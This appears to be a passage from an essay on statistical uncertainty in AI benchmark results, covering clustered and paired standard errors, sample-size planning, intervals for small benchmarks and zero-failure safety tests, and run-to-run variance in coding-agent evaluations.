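The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide while the real spread more than tripled. Resampling whole templates, a close relative of the clustered standard error, fixed most of the problem but not all when there were only 10 templates, because ten are too few to estimate how much templates differ. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) also reports that standard intervals fail for grouped questions when benchmarks are small.

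When there are too few groups, evaluators can take the correlation within groups from earlier results. If each group has *m* questions and the correlation between two questions in a group is *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). In Qiu's data *ρ* was 0.74, so ten problems per template gave a factor of 2.77, and widening the intervals by that factor restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. The correlation can also be small. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, and for a typical system the repository explained only about 3% of the variation in results. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories rather than at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

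### Why pairing narrows the interval

Pairing two models' results means subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question, then averaging the differences. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both models' scores, and much of that effect cancels out in the subtraction. Wang explains pairing by comparing exam scores. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the 10-point gap, so the gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better.

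How much cancels depends on how strongly the two models' results are correlated:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2 \cdot SE_A \cdot SE_B \cdot r}$$

Without pairing, the last term is missing. The correlation *r* is positive when the models tend to find the same questions hard, as most do. Miller's invented correlations are 0.50 on MATH, 0.64 on HumanEval and 0.37 on MGSM. (The HumanEval figures don't quite fit together. They imply a standard error of 2.6 for the difference, where the published interval uses 2.1. Zero is inside the interval either way.)

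Counting disagreements shows the same effect. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help show which is better. On MATH, the invented figures imply that only Galleon got about 640 questions right and only Dreadnought got about 510 right, so the models disagree on 23% of the benchmark. Two models with the same scores but uncorrelated results would disagree on 46%. Halving the disagreements halves the variance of the score difference, which makes its confidence interval about 30% narrower.

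Pairing doesn't change any of the three verdicts here, since the unpaired interval for MATH also excludes zero. It can change the verdict when the scores are closer or there are fewer questions. For two models that each get about half of HumanEval right, Wang calculates that a gap must be 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test and 8 points in a paired test. Pairing removes only the randomness from the choice of questions, not the randomness in each model's answers. If the evaluator also averages many answers to each question, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough.

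Results were similar with real training data. Wang used the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The unpaired analysis did not show a clear difference between them. In the paired analysis, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

Pairing requires results for each question, and developers often publish only totals. When they do, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb, based on a very large number of model pairs, that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Suppose two models score around 65% on 1,000 independent questions. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the difference between them probably has about the same, so a gap of less than 3 points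 could easily be luck.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Researchers can reverse this calculation before running an evaluation to find out how many questions they need. If *V* is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single question, the standard error of the average difference over *n* independent questions is √(*V*/*n*). At the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator declares a winner when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

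Now suppose the true difference is *δ*. The observed difference varies around *δ*, so if *δ* were exactly at the 1.96 mark, the evaluator would miss it half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, *δ* has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

Solving for *n* gives the sample-size formula:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{V}{\delta^2} \approx 7.85 \times \frac{V}{\delta^2}$$

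Miller splits *V* into parts:

$$V = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}$$

The term *ω*² measures how much the gap between the models' chances of success varies from question to question. The other two terms come from randomness in the answers, and they shrink as the number of answers per question, *K*, goes up. With *ω*² = 1/9 and no randomness in the answers, detecting a difference of 3 points takes

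$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{1/9}{0.03^2} \approx 969$$

questions. From this comes the advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

The figure of 969 questions should be 727. Miller derives the 1/9 from two models whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. By the paired formula, that correlation gives 1/12, not 1/9, which would require a correlation of one third.

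The assumption that answers contain no randomness matters more. It holds when an evaluator can read off the model's probability of choosing the right option, but not when the model writes out its reasoning and answers once. In the same example, each model then adds 1/6 to the variance, so *V* becomes 4/9 and the requirement rises to about 3,900 questions. Wang's rule of thumb, based on real results, gives a number between the two estimates. For models that score around 65%, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,000 questions, a 1-point difference about 18,000 and a 10-point difference about 180. If the questions come in groups, all of these numbers go up.

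When the number of questions is fixed, the formula for *δ* gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the benchmark would detect 80% of the time. It is 2.8 standard errors, or about 2 points on MATH, 6 on HumanEval and 5 on MGSM in the Galleon example. The observed differences on HumanEval and MGSM were only 3.1 and 2.7 points, and neither benchmark was likely to detect a true difference that small. For a benchmark of 198 questions, Miller finds that sampling ten answers per question instead of one would lower the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to 7.5.

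The required number of questions is the closest benchmark equivalent of GRADE's optimal information size (OIS), and the formulas are identical when the two models answer separate question sets. To distinguish a model at 65% from one at 62%, each separate set would need about 4,000 questions, the same number the OIS formula gives for each of two groups of patients. One shared set needs about half as many because both models can answer the same questions, whereas a patient can't go through both arms of a trial.

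As with the OIS, *δ* should be the smallest difference that would matter for the decision, fixed in advance, and not the difference observed.

### Large gains between models

Reviewers using GRADE check a result against the OIS when the effect seems implausibly large. A new model that raises accuracy from 60% to 80% halves the error rate, and Guyatt and colleagues would check a medical result of that size. A gain that large is not unusual between generations of AI models, so its size alone is a poor reason to doubt it.

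There is also evidence that gains like these hold up. For years, researchers compared image-recognition models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for both and ran existing models on them. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The later models should have lost most of their lead if years of competition on the same images had produced illusory progress.

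Early results have been less reliable in medicine. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID-19 Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared small and large trials of the same treatments. On average, odds ratios were 15% more favourable in the small trials than in the large ones, and 19% more favourable in small trials published before the first large trial.

Some of the reasons for this don't apply to benchmarks. Small trials can put healthier patients in one group by chance, whereas in a paired comparison both models answer the same questions. The questions may still happen to suit one model, but the standard error already accounts for that.

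Picking the highest-scoring of several model variants tends to overstate how good it is, even on large question sets, though by less than on small ones. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good variants on 164 questions, and luck moves each variant's score independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the top scorer will look 3.7 points better than it is. With 5,000 questions, the exaggeration would be about 0.7 points. It may be smaller in practice, because luck is rarely independent across similar models. Mania and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that this similarity is one reason why heavy reuse of test sets has done less damage than theory would suggest.

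A real gain can be exaggerated too. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (1976) points out that if researchers publish only large differences, the first few studies of a new medical treatment will almost always overstate its benefit, even when the treatment works. On HumanEval, with a standard error of 2.1 points, a difference has to exceed 4.1 points to be significant. If the true difference is 3 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by more than a third.

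*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) surveyed experiments from a major 2019 conference in which people judged computer-generated text. In 69% of them, the judges saw 100 items or fewer. Smaller experiments reported more variable and larger effects, though the tendency was slight. This pattern sometimes means that weak or negative results went unpublished. The survey covered human ratings rather than question sets with an answer key.

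The size check seems worth keeping for benchmarks, but a large gain alone should not trigger it. A large gain deserves suspicion when it comes from a small question set and the developer chose it from many attempts. *GRADE guidelines 6. Rating the quality of evidence* already allows reviewers to assume a larger effect in the OIS calculation if they have compelling prior information. If a developer's last few generations each gained 10 points on held-out questions, an evaluator could reasonably plan for 10 points and ask for about 180 questions. For a new prompt with no such record, the same evaluator might plan for 3 points and ask for 2,000.

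### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

All the intervals so far treat the questions as a sample. In a February 2026 report, Keller and colleagues examine what happens if the questions are not a sample. They use the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (198 difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). For each model, they estimate both benchmark accuracy, on those exact questions, and generalized accuracy, on similar questions in general.

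The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy, but it can add a lot. Suppose a model averages 80% on 198 questions with eight answers to each, and three quarters of the single-answer variance comes from differences between questions. The 95% interval is then about ±1 point for benchmark accuracy and ±5 points for generalized accuracy. If a similar model scored 3 points lower, the first model would be clearly better on these questions, but it would still be uncertain which is better at questions of this kind.

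NIST found the same ordering on GPQA-Diamond. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much wider than necessary. Using the repeated answers to each question narrowed both sets of intervals. For generalized accuracy, a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) gave the narrowest intervals.

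A GLMM in its simplest form describes each answer by the ability of the AI model and the difficulty of the question:

$$\log\frac{p_{mq}}{1 - p_{mq}} = a_m - d_q, \qquad d_q \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

Here *p* is the probability that AI model *m* answers question *q* correctly, *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The left-hand side converts *p* into log-odds, which can take any value. The mixed model treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation *τ*, and estimates both that curve and the abilities from the results.

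Both kinds of accuracy then follow from the same equation. To estimate benchmark accuracy, an analyst uses each question's estimated difficulty to calculate the model's probability of success on it, then averages these probabilities. To estimate generalized accuracy, the analyst averages over the whole bell curve of difficulties, including those that no question in the test has. Suppose a model has *a* = 1 and the difficulties have *τ* = 2. The model gets a question of average difficulty right 73% of the time, but its generalized accuracy is about 65%, because hard questions lower its chance of success more than easy ones raise it.

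The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell-shaped curve and, in this simple version, the same order of question difficulty for every AI model. NIST acknowledges this drawback and adds that a GLMM gives analysts some ways to check the assumptions. The difficulty estimates are also useful in themselves. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry was the hardest subject for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models.

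The fitted model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more from question to question. Asking each question again would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score.

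Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. Many analysts would treat these runs as 495 independent results per model, which gives an interval of about plus or minus 4 points for a model that solves 60%. The correct interval is about twice as wide for new problems of the same kind, and about half as wide for these 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to call. For each of those 12 pairs, a claim that the higher-ranked model is better would lose at least one level in GRADE's terms, though this is again only an illustration.

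### Whether the questions are a random draw

The wider intervals rest on the assumption that the questions were drawn at random from a larger population. Psychologists had strong reasons to adopt a similar assumption. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that the psychologist Herbert Clark used in 1973. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people on them and finds significantly higher results for nouns. Another picks different nouns and verbs and finds significantly higher results for verbs. Both have shown that their findings would hold for new people, but not that they would hold for new words. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, and the 2024 paper argues that many claims about what GPT-4 can do repeat it.

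Nobody draws benchmark questions at random, which is the obvious objection to treating them as a random sample. Zhou's team used the newest LeetCode problems available, which they describe as a census of one period. They call the random-sample assumption an idealisation, so they also report intervals for the fixed set of problems.

Evaluators can avoid the assumption by making claims only about the fixed set. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures*, recommends this for reporting results on a published benchmark and for comparing two models on the same problems, because anyone repeating the evaluation would use the same problems. If Galleon and Dreadnought each give the same answers on every run, then Dreadnought's five-problem lead on HumanEval has no uncertainty.

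That is true, but few people would have a use for it. A buyer wants to know which model will write better code at work, where none of the 164 HumanEval problems will come up. Wang would accept the fixed-set view only where the specific questions matter in themselves, as with an important open problem, and Ye agrees that broader questions about what a model can do usually concern a population. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what people mean when they compare models. For most decisions they seem to mean something broader than performance on the test, and in that case ignoring how the questions were chosen understates the uncertainty.

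We can also test the assumption that the questions behave like a random draw by writing a second set to the same recipe. If the assumption holds, scores should be nearly the same on both sets. When Recht's team rebuilt the two image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. At 75% accuracy, an interval from ImageNet's 50,000 test images is less than half a point either way, so sampling error can't explain the drop. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes it mainly to a shift in the kind of images rather than to models having adapted to the old test.

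Small choices in how the team built the new ImageNet test greatly affected the results. The team asked crowdworkers which images matched each label. On a version made up of the images that workers picked most often, the models did 2% better than on the original test. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced part of the drop first reported to bias in how the team had used those noisy picks to match the old images. The team had tried hard to collect images like the old ones, but that goal did not define the population precisely.

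Language models' scores on new versions of a benchmark don't always match the originals. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) reports a close match on a new test set for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark based on Wikipedia. GSM-Symbolic consists of 5,000 variants of 100 school mathematics questions. Scores fell across 25 models, and its creators suggested that the models don't really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reanalyses 20 of the models with a GLMM that allows for differences between the original questions, and finds a significant change in only 8. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder. After allowing for this, half of those 8 changes were no longer significant.

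GSM-Symbolic is also effectively smaller than its question count suggests. It has 5,000 questions, made up of 50 variants of each of 100 originals. With the correlation of 0.74 between variants that Qiu found for one small model, these are worth about 134 independent questions.

If the questions differ systematically from the ones people care about, widening the interval is the wrong remedy. GRADE calls this problem indirectness, and reviewers would rate the evidence down for it separately. The random-draw interval is then best read as a minimum, because it covers chance variation in which questions were drawn but not a badly defined population.

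Rebuilding a test changes the ranking of models less than it changes their scores. On the rebuilt image tests, all the models scored lower but kept nearly the same order, because the harder images affected them all. A threshold on one model's absolute score can give a different result on each version of a test. A safety rule for models scoring above 70% would have covered a model that scored 75% on the original ImageNet, but not the same model tested on the rebuilt version.

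## Scores from benchmarks with fewer than a hundred items

The usual formula for a confidence interval can give impossible answers when a benchmark is very small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al.) shows this with a 20-question LangChain benchmark of tool use, which means calling software functions to complete a task. If a model gets 17 of 20 right, the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 85%, or 69% to 101%. If it gets all 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the model's accuracy is known exactly.

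The formula relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title). Under this theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve from sample to sample. A bell curve is symmetric and unbounded, but a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. The interval runs past 100% once a model gets 17 of 20 questions right, 47 of 50, or 97 of 100. The problem matters little in the middle of the scale. For the chemistry score of 31 out of 50, the usual interval and the better Wilson interval differed by about one point at each end.

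### How often the usual interval misses

Nobody knows a real model's true accuracy, so Bowyer and colleagues used simulated models to measure how often confidence intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 sets of answers each for benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated this five times. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

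Coverage is much lower on smaller benchmarks. If all true accuracies are equally likely, so are all possible scores. On 3 questions, a model then gets none or all of them right half the time, and in those cases the interval has zero width and misses the true accuracy. Coverage is therefore about 50%. The same calculation gives about 77% for 10 questions and 87% for 30.

Average coverage figures combine ordinary and extreme scores. On 50 questions, the usual 95% interval contains a true accuracy of 60% about 94% of the time, which is close to the intended rate. It contains a true accuracy of 98% only about 64% of the time, because the model gets a perfect score in 36% of runs and the interval then has zero width. Bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the observed results, doesn't help with a perfect score. If all 20 answers are right, every resample also has 20 right answers,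 so the interval still has zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions, giving each group its own accuracy, scattered around the model's overall accuracy. On small benchmarks, 95% intervals based on either the simple or the clustered standard error contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time. Only a Bayesian method had the right coverage at every size. It generates many candidate pairs of values from a stated range of possibilities, one value for the overall accuracy and one for how alike the questions in a group are. It weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed results, and the interval is the middle 95% of the weighted accuracies.

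Paired comparisons also failed on small benchmarks. Suppose two models answer the same 20 questions, agree on 16, and the first model wins the other four. The usual paired interval for its lead runs from about 2 to 38 points, which excludes zero, so the first model looks better. But if the two were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and four tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

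The simulations favor the Bayesian methods because the simulated accuracies came from the same distribution that those methods assume, which almost guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also ran a fairer test, in which the simulated models were mostly strong or mostly weak but the Bayesian method still assumed an even spread. The result was weaker, but the Bayesian interval's coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the usual interval.

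### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Beta intervals

TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. According to the abstract quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, the best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 98% of the answers right, or 49 out of 50.

The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error recalculated for each candidate. In a formula, with *p̂* for the observed score, *n* for the number of questions and *z* = 1.96, its ends are

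$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The terms with *z*² pull the middle of the interval towards 50% and keep its width above zero even for a perfect score.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower end is the true accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of getting 49 or more right, and its upper end is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting 49 or fewer right. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true accuracy, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

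The Beta-posterior interval is Bayesian. If every true accuracy is considered equally likely before the test, then after *s* right answers out of *n* the true accuracy has the probability distribution Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*). The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution, which is Beta(50, 2) for 49 right answers out of 50.

| Method | 95% interval for 49 out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 94.1% to 101.9% |
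| Wilson | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 89.4% to 99.9% |
| Beta posterior | 89.6% to 99.5% |

Suppose a physics group would stop checking the agent's answers if its true accuracy on such problems were above 90%. By the usual formula, the whole interval is above the threshold with four points to spare, and a reviewer applying GRADE's reasoning would not rate down. By each of the other methods, the interval just includes 90%, and the reviewer would rate down one level, while noting a close call. (This rating, like the others in this section, is an illustration.)

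Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Beta interval and consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious. That seems right for a leaderboard. Someone certifying that a system is safe might still prefer Clopper–Pearson, because it guarantees at least the stated coverage and its intervals are only slightly wider on 50 questions.

The Beta curve also gives direct probabilities, which helps when comparing models from their totals alone. If one model gets 18 of 20 right and another gets 15, the usual methods show only that the difference isn't significant. The Beta curves give a probability of about 88% that the first model is better. This figure assumes that all accuracies were equally likely beforehand and ignores that both models answered the same questions.

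*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* gives no sample size above which the usual formula is safe, apart from the "few hundred" in its full title. There is little reason to look for one, because the better methods take a line or two of code and do no worse on large benchmarks.

### When nothing goes wrong

Safety tests often end with no failures, which is when the usual formula for the standard error is least useful. If a developer sends a model 20 requests for harmful material and it refuses every one, the observed rate of harmful answers and its estimated standard error are both 0%.

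If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of 20 trials in a row without one is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance is 2.5% when *p* is 16.8%, so the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 0% to about 17%. A developer who only wants to know how high the rate might be can use a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% at the upper end and comes to about 14%. Under either limit, 20 refusals out of 20 are compatible with a model that gives a harmful answer to one request in eight.

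To plan a test, the developer can turn the calculation round and ask how many clean trials would rule out a given rate with 95% one-sided confidence:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| To show that the rate is below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a model gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time takes 299 trials if none of the answers is harmful, and 473 if one is. Even a rate of 0.1% is not obviously low, since it would mean a thousand harmful answers in a million requests of the kind tested.

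The trials also have to be independent. A developer could collect 300 clean answers by sending 30 requests ten times each. That would support a low rate on those 30 requests, but if each request either always gets past the model's defences or never does, there are only 30 independent trials, and the rate on new requests could be as high as 9.5%.

A Bayesian analysis doesn't make up for a shortage of data. If we start by assuming that all failure rates are equally likely, 20 trials without a failure leave only a 19% probability that the true rate is below 1%. A developer might reasonably argue that low rates are far more likely, because the model was trained to refuse and earlier models had low rates. Starting from that assumption would give a much more reassuring result, but mostly because of the assumption rather than the trials. Bowyer and colleagues avoid such informative starting assumptions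 because the choice is hard to justify and can bias the result.

A reviewer might be assessing the claim that the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of such requests, where a rate above 10% would count as a serious danger. The interval from 0% to 17% crosses both thresholds, so the reviewer could rate down two levels. The usual formula would lead to no deduction, even though the test was small.

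### Research judgement on 92 pairs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weak ones. Ten safety researchers scored model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher who reported strong confidence scored the two at least 2 points apart. A model has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred, so guessing would score 50%.

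Of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Each model judged every pair of proposals four times, in both orders and with and without the question that had prompted them, and the average of its probabilities gave one verdict per pair. A score of 60% on 92 pairs is about 55 right, which gives a Wilson interval of 50% to 69%. This agrees with the intervals of roughly ±10 points per model that Baig and colleagues report in their summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, where they warn that the models are difficult to rank.

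The interval touches 50% and excludes 77%. At face value, this makes it uncertain whether Fable 5 does better than guessing and fairly clear that it does worse than researchers, though both conclusions need some care.

The paper describes Fable 5 as narrowly above chance, but it is the best of 19 models, and if all 19 guessed independently, the highest score would average close to 60%. The 19 scores average 52% with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, compared with the 5.2 expected from pure guessing on 92 pairs. Real models share some of their mistakes, which makes their scores bunch together more than independent guesses would, so part of this spread could still reflect real differences between the models, though there is little sign of that in the scores alone.

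Changing the prompt also changed the ranking. When the models saw examples of the researchers' ratings along with the scoring guide, Moonshot's Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Fable 5 scored 59%. Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% when asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction of the researcher's.

Better evidence for Fable 5 is its improvement with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest. This 12-point gain is a little over two standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb for paired scores. However, Fable 5 was the only model that improved in both of the test's formats, and finding one such model among many is less surprising than if it had been the only one tested.

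Fable 5 also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, with an interval of 58% to 78%, which is well above the 50% expected from guessing. This implies that the model got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, something the researchers had instructions not to do. If so, the overall 60% mixes some real judgement with a systematic error, and more pairs of the same kind would not separate the two. The comparison between types of pair was made after the fact and has only 18 pairs on one side, so it is little more than a lead for further testing.

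The human figure is also an estimate. It comes from 85 pairs, because the comparison scores tied on the other seven, and a simple interval for it runs from 67% to 85%. The gap between researchers and Fable 5 is about 18 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives an interval of 4 to 31 points for the gap, which still excludes zero.

But the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, and four of those appear ten times each. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. Some proposals appeared even more often before the team discarded surplus pairs, and the human score could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs were discarded. Removing every pair that includes one of the four most common proposals leaves 52 pairs that are closer to independent. Fable 5 scored 62% on these, and the researchers scored about 70%.

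| Claim | Estimate | 95% interval | Threshold | Illustrative rating for imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 does better than guessing (92 pairs) | 60% | 50% to 69% | 50% | Down one level, a close call |
| Fable 5 does worse than researchers (92 pairs) | 60% | 50% to 69% | 77% | No deduction |
| Fable 5 does worse than researchers (52 pairs) | 62% | 48% to 74% | 70% | Down one level |

The last row seems to give a fairer comparison with humans, despite having fewer pairs, because the interval in the row above was calculated as if overlapping pairs were independent.

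It is also unclear what the human figure represents, a separate problem that is closer to what GRADE calls indirectness. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, counting judgements made at any level of confidence. When *TASTE* was discussed on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could talk their judgements over. The research team accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

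### What small benchmarks are good for

A benchmark with only 50 items can still be worth building, because good items are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a benchmark on understanding contracts, whose 510 documents were labelled by law students and checked by lawyers at an estimated cost of $2 million. FrontierMath needed more than 60 mathematicians for about 300 problems. They add that large benchmarks mostly consist of simpler questions that many models have already mastered and that don't resemble what people use the models for.

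OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) makes a similar case for BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. Everyday experiments can fail or give blurry images and conflicting results. Benchmarks built from the figures in scientific papers may miss this, since scientists select those figures for publication. A benchmark of a thousand published figures would give a narrower confidence interval, but it would measure something less useful.

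Small benchmarks can also detect large differences. The rule of thumb that gave 180 questions for a 10-point gap between two models gives about 20 for a 30-point gap, though the approximation is rough at that size. A score of 49 out of 50 is more than enough to show that a model's true accuracy is above 80%.

Breaking down a large benchmark's results by category often leaves few items in each. FrontierMath has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Pooling the categories gives a more precise average, but that average doesn't measure how well the model does in any one of them.

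A hierarchical model is a compromise between the separate scores and the average. It treats the categories' true accuracies as draws from a shared distribution, and estimates how spread out that distribution is. Each category's estimate is then a weighted average of its own score and the overall mean, where the weight on its own score is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of the true accuracies and *SE* the standard error of a single category's score.

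Suppose a benchmark has ten categories of 20 questions each, a mean score of 60%, and category scores with a standard deviation of 15 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, which leaves a *τ* of roughly 10, so *w* is a little under a half. A category with 18 out of 20 right (90%) gets an estimate of about 74%, with an interval about a third narrower than it would be without the other categories. For the 19 models on *TASTE*, the same formula gives a weight near zero because the scores are no more spread out than guesses would be, so every model's estimate is near 52%.

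A hierarchical model gains precision by assuming that a benchmark's categories resemble one another. This is often sensible for branches of mathematics but riskier in a safety test, which may be meant to find the one kind of request that an AI model handles far worse than the rest. With few trials per category, the hierarchical model will pull that result towards the average, so an evaluator who uses one should publish the raw counts next to its estimates.

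## The same coding agent run many times

A coding agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the program that gives it a task, lets it run commands and edit files, and passes back the results. Agents take many steps per task, and an agent that solves a task on one run may fail it on the next with nothing changed. Benchmarks for agents usually report pass@1, the probability that the agent solves a task in one attempt, averaged over tasks. Most researchers estimate it by running the agent once on each task.

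### Ten runs on 500 tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such a score depends on luck. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. In each task, the agent must fix a real problem in an open-source project, and automated tests check the fix. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, R2E-Gym and nano-agent (a minimal one they wrote), at both its recommended temperature and temperature zero. Each of the 12 configurations went through the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts averaging about 31 tool calls each.

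The table shows the average score over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
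| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating these figures as universal and advises teams to measure the spread in their own setup. The gap also grows with the number of runs, from an average of about three standard deviations with ten runs to about five with 100.

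The standard deviation is more useful. At its median value of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. If a paper reports an improvement from 31% to 33% based on one run each, the difference may therefore be due entirely to chance.

Bjarnason and colleagues call single-run evaluation methodologically unsound, which seems too strong. For a score of 34.4% on 500 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which already includes the random variation from running the agent only once. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports single runs with error estimates of this kind. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding model solved 439 of 731 tasks before extra training and 474 after it, and the 95% interval for the gain is −0.2 to 9.7 points. The interval includes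 zero, so readers can see that the evidence for a gain is weak. Single-run scores become a problem when developers publish them without an interval.

### Why identical attempts come apart

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so in theory every run should produce the same output. In the experiment, setting the temperature to zero didn't lower the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and in four it rose. The rises may be due to chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten scores is very uncertain. An estimate of 1.5 is compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to 2.7.

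The randomness that remains comes partly from rounding. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the calculation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, says the main cause is the constantly changing load on the servers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

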